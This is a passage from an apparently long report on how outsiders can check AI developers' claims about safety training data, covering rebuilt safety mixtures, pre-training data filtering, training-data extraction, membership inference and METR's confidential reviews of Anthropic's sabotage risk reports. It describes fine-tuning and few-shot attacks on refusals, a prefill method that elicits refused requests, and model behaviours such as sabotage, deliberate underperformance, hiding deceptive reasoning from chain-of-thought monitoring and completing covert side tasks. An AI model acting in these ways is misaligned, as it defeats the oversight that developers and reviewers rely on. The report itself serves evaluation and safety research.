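| Scoring model | Private, with access to the rules | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
| Examples kept | Not stated | 1,000 | 500 | Those that passed the filter |
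| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Not in the rule-based version | Yes |

None of these studies used any of OpenAI's own mixture, so none of them tests it. The starting models may matter as much as the data. OpenAI's model wrote its own training examples, so it had no teacher-student gap like the one Pathmanathan and Huang measured. Their finding about base models might still apply to o1, but checking would require access to o1's base model.

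The rebuilds are better evidence about the method in general than about o1. Wang and colleagues showed that policies, chains of thought and a strict filter can make small reasoning models much safer with data that anyone can download. This makes OpenAI's effect claim more plausible but doesn't show that it is true of o1, which may owe its good results partly to other training. Nor can a rebuild verify a provenance claim about which prompts OpenAI used. Having a model generate substitutes for its own safety data, as Fang and colleagues did, might bring a rebuild closer to the original.

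### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training data

Other developers try to keep dangerous information out of a model from the start. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered by a classifier to remove documents about weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%.

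Anthropic's headline figure for this result was a 33% reduction. Since guessing would score 25%, Chen and colleagues counted only the accuracy above that level:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a reasonable way to measure lost knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little of that knowledge to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The paired design isolates the effect of the filter well, although Chen and colleagues don't mention repeating the training with other random seeds. They didn't release the models, data or classifier, and gave the model's size only as "medium", so outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic. The experiment also doesn't establish that Anthropic used this filter to train any commercially available Claude model.

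In the same month, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a separate study of the same idea, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers observed that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The study documents all of this for its own filtering. They worked with proxy knowledge, biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, which made the study safer to publish.

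O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first searches for words from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers, and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents with little computation. A small classifier can then process the rest and select which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some they used both stages, and for others a stricter version that removed every document the word list had caught.

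They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, with no knowledge of biology. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one 33.9%, a fall of about 52% by Chen and colleagues' formula. The questions, models and filters all differ from theirs, so this doesn't show that the open filter is better. Filtering lowered general-knowledge scores by about one point.

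The larger claim in *Deep Ignorance* is that the effect of filtering lasts. The filtered models still resisted relearning the missing biology after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, whereas earlier methods that suppress knowledge after pre-training had failed far sooner. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues released the code, the models and their main training mixtures, but out of caution kept back their "dataset of filtered pretraining data". The release let others challenge their results with the kind of check that nobody can run on Anthropic's models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a quick adjustment to some of the unfiltered model's parameters that leaves its outputs unchanged but makes the model relearn the biology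 more slowly than the strictly filtered one does. No data had been removed, so slow relearning can't be due only to missing information. The filtered models still know less to begin with, but it is now less certain how long they would resist a determined attacker.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found filtering fairly easy to undo, in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code as too hazardous to release. But they published the filtering thresholds, model design and training settings, and because their sequences came from public sources, a well-equipped outsider could use these details to come close to rebuilding the experiment.

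### Testing another team's models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went beyond filtering. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, rewrote some harmful web pages to explain why the content was harmful, turned others into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and attached warning tags to unsafe passages. They reported that using all these methods together reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. They released a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the classifier and large parts of the data.

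Because these models were public, O'Brien and colleagues could test two of them in an appendix: a baseline and one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They used several kinds of attack to try to make each model comply with harmful requests, and had GPT-4o grade 250 held-out cases. On average, the filtered versions resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better, but they were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of a model complying.

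This suggests that filtering alone contributed little to robustness. It is consistent with the 8.4% figure, which came from the full combination and from different tests. O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation that would also fit their own results: filtering can remove precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as laboratory methods, but not a general willingness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They warn that results from models this small may not hold for larger ones. If their explanation is right, an evaluator can infer very little from a biology filter's success about a developer's claim to have filtered out toxicity.

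### Retesting a public safety mixture

Bianchi and colleagues published their safety examples in 2023, and other researchers have since tried them on problems the original experiments did not cover. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied models that learn good behaviour in one setting and repeat it where it is wrong. For example, they trained four models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is sensible, such as advice to scientists who want others to be able to check their work. They then asked the models about situations where privacy matters, such as handling app users' personal data. The models gave bad advice in 0.2% to 2.4% of cases before training and in 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

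Bakman and colleagues then mixed in general safety data, using either 500 to 4,000 examples from a newer collection or the 2,483-example set from Bianchi and colleagues. Neither reliably prevented the problem. The rate of bad advice stayed high even when examples from the newer collection outnumbered the training examples four to one. Just 50 examples of good privacy advice brought the rate back to its original level.

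The new result limits how far the original claim extends, but it is not a failed replication. Bianchi and colleagues had claimed that their examples reduce compliance with harmful instructions, and bad advice about privacy is a different failure. Bakman and colleagues used the actual examples, so nobody can blame the outcome on a poor imitation. A company with a private mixture could respond to the same finding by saying that its own data covers privacy, and outsiders couldn't check.

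The study also gives reason to be wary of claims about what training data contains. A language model had screened all the training examples and removed the few it judged misaligned, so a developer could truthfully have said that the data contained nothing harmful. The change barely showed up in broader safety tests, so an evaluator who inspected every example and ran the usual benchmarks could have missed it.

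### How much a failed rebuild should count

Suppose that an outsider follows a published description, trains a model and sees no improvement in safety. The developer's claim might be false, or the outsider might have guessed a missing part wrongly. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the two. If a is the chance that a rebuild succeeds when the claim is true, and b is the chance that it succeeds when the claim is false, then after a failure

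odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

These numbers are invented for illustration. The outsider starts 70% confident in the claim, which is odds of 7 to 3. With parts of the recipe missing, the rebuild has a 60% chance of success if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since the outsider's own ingredients might work even though the developer's did not. With the full data and code, those chances are 95% and 5%.

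| | Success if claim is true | Success if claim is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts missing | 60% | 20% | 88% | 54% |
| Full artifacts | 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |

When parts of the recipe are missing, a failed rebuild only halves the odds that the claim is true, and the outsider still thinks it slightly more likely true than false. The same failure with the full artifacts would leave the outsider almost certain that the claim is false. The developer's secrecy therefore makes it much harder for a failed test to discredit a false claim. It also weakens the support for a true claim, because a successful rebuild is less convincing than a successful reproduction.

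O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Anthropic researchers had earlier shown that fine-tuning on invented documents could change what a model believes. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to use this method to make their filtered models more secure, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false details and added the results to the last stage of pre-training. The false papers brought no convincing benefit and often increased the models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers were too inconsistent to teach any coherent false belief, or that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. If so, the failure came from how the documents were written and is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic's original result was sound.

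Several failed rebuilds are stronger evidence than one, but only if the failures have different causes. With the invented figures, three independent failures would lower belief from 70% to about 23%. But rebuilders tend to share ingredients. Pathmanathan and Huang reused Wang and colleagues' prompts, and both Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues filtered their data with GPT-4o. If a shared ingredient causes two rebuilds to fail, the second failure adds little evidence.

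Outsiders could replace the invented 60% with a measured figure. Olmo 3's developers have published both their safety data and a description of it. Several teams could rebuild the data from the description alone, train the same starting model on their versions, and measure how often those versions had the same effect as the real data. If they nearly always did, failing to reproduce a private recipe's effect from an equally detailed description would be strong evidence against the developer's claim.

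## Recovering training data from the model

When a developer releases a model's weights but not its safety data, outsiders can try to recover some of that data from the model. Some researchers sample text from a model and look for copies of its training examples. Others start with a particular example and test whether the model was trained on it.

### Why a model repeats its training data

Fine-tuning makes the training responses more probable. A model trained on an example several times, or on many similar examples, may therefore reproduce it exactly or closely when someone samples from the model. Researchers call this memorisation.

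Prompts might seem harder to recover than responses. Developers usually compute the loss over the response alone, so the training never directly teaches the model to write prompts. Barbero and colleagues found that models repeat prompts anyway, sometimes word for word, and they offer a tentative explanation. Take one training step of size η on a response A to a prompt Q. The log-probability of the prompt then changes by roughly

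η × ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

Each ∇ term is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. When the two directions partly align, their product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more probable. This matters for safety data because the prompts are often what a developer most wants to keep private.

### Sampling OLMo 2's fine-tuning data

Barbero and colleagues used the chat template, the set of markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Developers usually introduce these markers after pre-training, so a model associates them with its later training data. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the markers. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and collected a million samples of what the model wrote next.

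The researchers looked for copies by converting every sample, and each of the 939,000 examples in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning set, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then found the closest training example to each sample and counted the sample as memorised if the similarity score was at least 0.95, where identical texts score 1. They chose this threshold by reading examples at different scores.

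The usual method, which counts the character edits needed to turn one text into another, missed at least nine-tenths of the matches by a conservative estimate. In one sample, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked answer but changed the incorrect answer choices. The pair's similarity score was 0.986 using embeddings but only 0.699 using edit counts, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

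Barbero and colleagues present the recovery rates as histograms and give no overall percentage. In a separate test of 1,000 samples, the average best match was 0.892, so a typical sample fell below the threshold. Without the user marker, the average was 0.857. The model was also more likely to reproduce training examples that came in several versions or resembled text from earlier training.

A score of 0.95 also allows differences that could matter for safety data. In one matching pair, both texts had the same story about a girl's height, but she was 54 inches tall in the sample and 55 in the training example. This hardly matters in a school mathematics problem, but a changed quantity in a chemical recipe could determine whether the text is dangerous. A match like this would therefore not settle a content claim about weapons.

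An outside evaluator faces a more basic obstacle. The researchers could identify matches only because OLMo 2's training data is public. Someone who samples a model with private data gets similar-looking text but can't tell close copies from examples the model made up.

The samples were still useful as training data. Barbero and colleagues filtered about 930,000 of them with Gemini 2.5 and used them to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B, then compared the result with a version trained on the original set. Scores were similar on most of eight benchmarks. The model trained on the samples scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.5% against 73.8%), but much lower on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). None of the benchmarks measured refusals of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the recovered data would reproduce a model's safety.

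They also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to reproduce text. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public mathematics model, repeated some of its training questions exactly. The researchers also trained a model on 57,000 recovered questions and answers, and it performed about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as one trained on the original data.

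### A stand-in for private safety data

Fang and colleagues adapted this idea to safety data with GR-SAP, which has a model generate a substitute for its own safety data. They wrote a message telling the model that it had refused a specific request about a topic such as theft or privacy, and asking it to repeat the request. They also wrote the first words of the model's reply so that it would continue with a request. For each of 38 topics, they collected 512 candidate requests, then removed duplicates, off-topic requests and those with unusually predictable or unpredictable wording.

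The model then answered the remaining requests, and some answers were unsafe. Llama 3, for example, agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. The researchers used the WildGuard classifier to find the unsafe answers and had the model replace them with refusals. Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on a single high-end GPU.

To justify calling the result a proxy for the original data, Fang and colleagues split the difference between the two datasets into two parts. With D_KL again measuring how far apart two distributions are,

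D_KL(original ‖ stand-in) = D_KL(original prompts ‖ stand-in prompts) + E_x[D_KL(original responses to x ‖ model's responses to x)]

where E_x is an average over the original prompts. The split is exact. The probability of a prompt and response together is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The first term, the query shift, measures how much the prompts differ. Suppose the original prompts are half about fraud and half about weapons, while the stand-in prompts are 80% about fraud and 20% about weapons. The query shift is then at least 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, however good the responses are. If the original contains a kind of prompt that the stand-in could never contain, the term is infinite.

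The second term, which the researchers call the alignment residual, measures how far the model's responses differ from those in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning is designed to minimise this gap, and Fang and colleagues assume that it is negligible. That assumption is reasonable for the OLMo 2 model they tested, which had just finished supervised fine-tuning, but less safe for a model that has since gone through other training.

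An outsider can't measure either term without the original data. Fang and colleagues had that data for OLMo 2 and compared the stand-in with it using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The stand-in scored 0.455 for prompts and 0.646 for responses, while three public safety datasets scored 0.25 to 0.32 for prompts and 0.22 to 0.27 for responses. The stand-in was clearly closer to the original than the public datasets were, but 0.455 is weak support for the researchers' view that the query shift is minimal. They also measured similarity before replacing the unsafe answers, so the scores don't describe the data they finally used.

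### Similar effects, different data

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the mixture. The table shows average harmful-response rates across the five tasks.

| Model | Before task training | No safety data | Original data | Stand-in | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
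| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | Private | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | Private | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | Private | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

The researchers conclude that the stand-in is a reliable proxy for the original data. It preserved safety well, especially in Llama 3, where the rate fell from 6.28% without safety data to 0.58%. The results provide much less evidence about whether the stand-in resembles the private data.

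Only OLMo 2 allowed a direct comparison between the stand-in and the original data. Task training raised its harmful-response rate by only about a third of a percentage point, which left little room for one good dataset to outperform another. The stand-in beat the original by 0.10 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The tie is still informative because both public datasets made OLMo 2 less safe, but it comes from the easiest of the four cases.

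With Llama 3, Fang and colleagues got a rate of 5.91% when they used the generated data without replacing the unsafe answers, barely better than with no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, while replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%, far below the model's rate before task training. Most of the benefit therefore came from new refusals that the researchers had asked for, and these may be quite unlike anything in Meta's dataset.

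On Mistral, Aegis did slightly better than the stand-in, but the difference was well within the variation between runs, so it is not evidence that Aegis resembles Mistral's private safety data. The grading also adds some doubt, because WildGuard both selected which answers to replace and graded the finished models.

An evaluator could still read the generated requests for clues about what a model learned to refuse, but the researchers supplied the 38 topics themselves. A model asked for an example of a refused request about environmental damage will probably write one whether or not its developer included any in the training data.

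### Testing whether a model has seen an example

Membership inference tests whether a candidate example was in the training set. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the example and classifies it as training data, or a member, if the loss is low enough. Short or predictable text also has a low loss, so better tests correct for this, for instance by subtracting the loss under another model.

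Researchers usually summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) measured how well 13 tests work on a model trained at a realistic scale. They trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model on 2.15 million supervised examples, then on preference pairs and finally with reinforcement learning. Before each stage, they randomly set aside some examples to serve as non-members. The best test had an average AUC of only 0.558.

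Detection depended heavily on the size of the training set. A test based on loss alone scored 0.789 when the researchers trained on 10,000 examples and 0.618 when they trained on a million. Supervised examples were easier to detect than preference or reinforcement-learning data, and comparing the model with its base version raised the best scores for supervised examples to between 0.77 and 0.85. An evaluator with both versions of an open-weight model therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting supervised refusals, although none of the four kinds of data in the study was safety data.

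Even a fairly good test produces many false positives when members are rare. On the model trained on 10,000 examples, one test found about 60% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Suppose an evaluator applies a test this accurate to 10,000 public harmful prompts, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test would flag about 60 members and 495 non-members, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

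Many earlier results were too optimistic because the members and non-members were different kinds of text. In *WildTrace*, a test separated mathematics problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.949, although the model had trained on neither group. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of 18 tests on OLMo 2 then scored 0.68. Mismatched groups raised some scores and lowered others, by as much as 0.42. An evaluator who compares suspected safety prompts with ordinary questions could easily conclude that a model trained on those prompts when it did not.

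Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a developer used some data, the accuser must show that the test would rarely give the same result for a model trained without it. Outsiders can't show this because they can't retrain a large model with the data left out. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem by estimating how well the text alone predicts whether it was in the training data, then correcting for that. This gives a valid lower bound on how much the model reveals about its training data. But their method needs some texts known to be in the training data, and an outsider usually has none for a private safety set.

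Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. An auditor may therefore learn that a model trained on a certain kind of example without being able to say which ones. Public safety datasets contain many similar requests, so a flagged prompt may only mean that the developer used something like it.

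Weak evidence from single examples can add up, however. Suppose Heron's developer gives an evaluator 1,000 examples from SafeMix and another 1,000 that it wrote in the same way and held out at random. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.56 means that the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.21 standard deviations. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.045, so the evaluator could be confident that the first group was in the training set. This would support the provenance claim that Heron trained on SafeMix, but only if the developer had chosen the held-out examples at random. It would not show whether Heron had also trained on something else.

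### Stronger tests and their limits

More computing power helps, but only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to improve one of the strongest known tests. The improved test worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

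Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, trained the target model itself to reconstruct candidate texts. They showed it the beginning of each text and used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resembled the real ending. Text that the model has already seen should be easier to reconstruct. Their method beat the next best by 10.7% on average, and reached an AUC of 0.859 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In that test, the problems in the training data dated from 2021 to 2024 and the others from 2025, so differences between the years may have helped the method distinguish them. The method requires both the model's weights and the candidate texts.

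The way a developer trains a model affects how much of the training data an outsider can detect. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a test detected 82.6% of the examples used to fine-tune all the parameters of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When the researchers used the same data with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the test detected 1.5%. A test may therefore miss examples that were in the training data because of how the model was trained.

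Data used in reinforcement learning is even harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test called Self-Critique for this stage because likelihood-based tests become unreliable there. Self-Critique scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the reinforcement-learning data in *WildTrace*, no better than guessing. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without strengthening the usual signs that an example was in the training data.

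These results are compatible with Barbero and colleagues' recovery of reinforcement-learning questions. A recovery experiment succeeds if the model repeats some of its training questions, even if a membership test can't separate typical training questions from similar ones that the model never saw. Training may make both kinds more probable.

### Closed models

Most of these methods fail or become much weaker when outsiders can only send messages to a model. The provider adds the chat markers, so outsiders can't leave the user's turn empty and let the model fill it in. Barbero and colleagues note that their attack doesn't apply directly to closed models, although an attacker might find a way to imitate the markers. GR-SAP has a similar limitation because it depends on controlling where the model's reply begins.

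Membership tests usually need the probability that the model assigns to each token of the candidate text. In *WildTrace*, the tests that scored the model's own output instead averaged between 0.49 and 0.50. Yin and colleagues' method requires permission to train the model.

A developer could allow much better tests without releasing weights, by returning token probabilities for texts that an approved evaluator submits. The evaluator might not need the base model for comparison. With a million training examples, Zhang, Liu and Wei got slightly better results by comparing their model with a small Llama model than with its own base version. The evaluator would still need candidate examples, and the developer would have to supply them if the dataset is private.

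### What recovery means for secrecy

For open-weight models, recovering training data gives evaluators a little evidence about private data and weakens one argument for keeping it private. Hsiung and colleagues argue that developers should keep safety data confidential because attackers could weaken a model's refusals faster by choosing fine-tuning data that resembles it.

Keeping the file private offers less protection if anyone with the weights can generate approximate copies of its contents. Attackers can also generate requests, as Fang and colleagues did, and keep the ones the model answers unsafely. It is less clear whether approximate copies would be good enough for the attack Hsiung and colleagues describe, since they measured similarity using the actual safety data.

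The material that developers have most reason to withhold may also be the hardest to recover. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat training examples when the data contained many similar ones. Unlike ordinary refusals, expert-written weapons prompts probably don't have many similar examples. If the same pattern holds for safety data, secrecy still protects the most hazardous prompts, even in an open-weight model. An evaluator who samples the model and finds no weapons information would then have learned little about whether the training data contained any.

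## Inspection inside the company

An evaluator who can read a developer's files does not need to recover training data from the model. Several AI companies now give selected outsiders some of this access, under agreements that keep much of the material confidential.

### How a confidential review works

The company usually starts by sharing an unredacted document that sets out its case for a model's safety. The reviewers, who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, reply with written questions. They may also interview staff and ask for written assurances about facts they can't check. The company marks the passages it wants to remove from the public version, and the reviewers may comment on its reasons. Before the reviewers publish, the company checks their text for confidential information.

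Reviewers keep some of this material from their own colleagues too. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also mean that fewer people at METR can check a reviewer's reasoning.

In a review of this kind, the developer selects most of the evidence and the reviewers criticise it. An auditor would decide what to examine and collect the evidence independently. The difference matters for safety data because a developer can argue that a model is safe without showing anyone a training file.

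### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) documents how METR reviewed that report in unusual detail. METR received a draft on 20 August, exchanged questions and revisions with Anthropic for about two months, and then agreed that the risk was low.

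Besides the unredacted report, Anthropic shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a particular capability threshold. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested. All of this concerned the models and their behaviour, and METR doesn't describe reading any of the training data.

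Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the markings were accurate, so readers knew that the company had not quietly cut anything else from the text. Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria:

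- Scope: what kinds of information the company removed.
- Justification: whether the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction bears on the reviewers' disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. Publishing the details would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors, and METR thought the effect on transparency or safety would have been marginal or even negative. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence on how far Opus 4's capabilities exceeded those of an earlier model. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Apart from some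 details about Opus 4.1, METR considered this the only redacted material that affected its assessment.

The verdict on redactions might be different for a claim about safety data. The details of Anthropic's data filter mattered little to whether Opus 4 could sabotage research, but they would matter much more to a claim that the filter had removed information about weapons. METR read a description of the filtering, and there is no mention that METR tested the filter or checked what it had let through. METR could judge whether the secrecy was reasonable, but its review is not evidence that the filter worked.

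### What rested on Anthropic's word

Some of METR's conclusions depended on facts about training that it couldn't establish by testing the model. It therefore sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions and asked the company to say, with a brief explanation, whether it could confirm each one. Three of them show what kinds of facts were at stake:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Such training could make capability tests misleading.
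- Nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point during training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning while still acting on them.

METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To guard against false answers, it asked Anthropic to make them available to its employees, who might notice mistakes. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview one person and had noticed no substantial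 inconsistencies.

A single interview is a weak check. Suppose an answer is false and 30% of the employees who know the subject would reveal this if asked. One interview would expose the error 30% of the time, while ten would expose it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). These figures assume that the interviewees are a fair sample of knowledgeable staff, which volunteers may not be.

Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had at first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company had been mistaken about its own training, much as it was when it accidentally left a dataset out of Claude 4. However, Anthropic did the investigating, and if it had looked in the wrong place, METR would have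 had no training records with which to find the error.

METR could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates either. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that the company had received no staff reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

If the developer of the invented model Heron told METR that its SafeMix dataset contained no weapons information, the same process could confirm that the developer said this and that at least one employee believed it. That is useful evidence, since a company takes some risk in lying to a reviewer whose questions its own staff can read. But the developer might sincerely believe the claim and be wrong, because its harm classifier missed the same examples that everyone else missed.

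### The March 2026 review

The same four redaction criteria appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should have mentioned operational security. It accepted that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but suggested the company could release some information from one passage with little downside.

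These criteria apply only to text that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of what it told METR in private never appeared in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that information. A developer can therefore avoid this review by leaving information out of the document from the start. METR later reviewed a section of another Anthropic report that contained no specific redactions, and again considered evidence the public had not seen.

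The March review comes closer to training data than the first one did. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for incentives to seek power in its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which it trains its models. METR called the lack of information about this a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor after Anthropic privately shared more about the results, additional scans and human review. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check that these looked no more worrying than the rest. METR doesn't describe running a scan of its own. It recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for such work and have people verify the models' judgements.

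Anthropic had published a report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological issues and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

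A survey of Anthropic staff shows why evaluators prefer to interview employees privately. Anthropic asked 16 of them whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought so. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was unsure how much the follow-up influenced them, but thought it might have put them under pressure.

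Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a power that METR wanted to remove from future agreements. The company allowed publication, and METR changed only the wording of one minor point that had revealed too much about how training differed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR also published its earlier version and listed the two significant and six minor objections it had dropped after Anthropic revised the report. In May, METR (2026) again released both versions of a review. Publishing both versions lets readers see where a company's revisions changed the reviewers' minds and judge whether those changes were justified.

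### Redactions in METR's November 2026 report

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is about how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. Although it does not directly concern safety data, it is the best available evidence of how much a company may remove when an evaluator studies something commercially important.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR had much deeper access than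 in 2025, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's evaluators. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

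Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence supports it, but they can't check the reasoning that connects the two. That reasoning involved a good deal of judgement, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't see it.

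Access to the private material let METR compare what Anthropic wrote for different audiences. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement left out most of the uncertainty, though it was not exactly false. A developer could likewise leave out uncertainty about a safety dataset by publishing one estimate of its effect and keeping the less favourable runs private.

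In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In this review, METR described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. How much Anthropic redacts clearly varies by subject, and a safety-training mixture may be heavily redacted, since Anthropic lists training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive.

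### The agreements of late 2026

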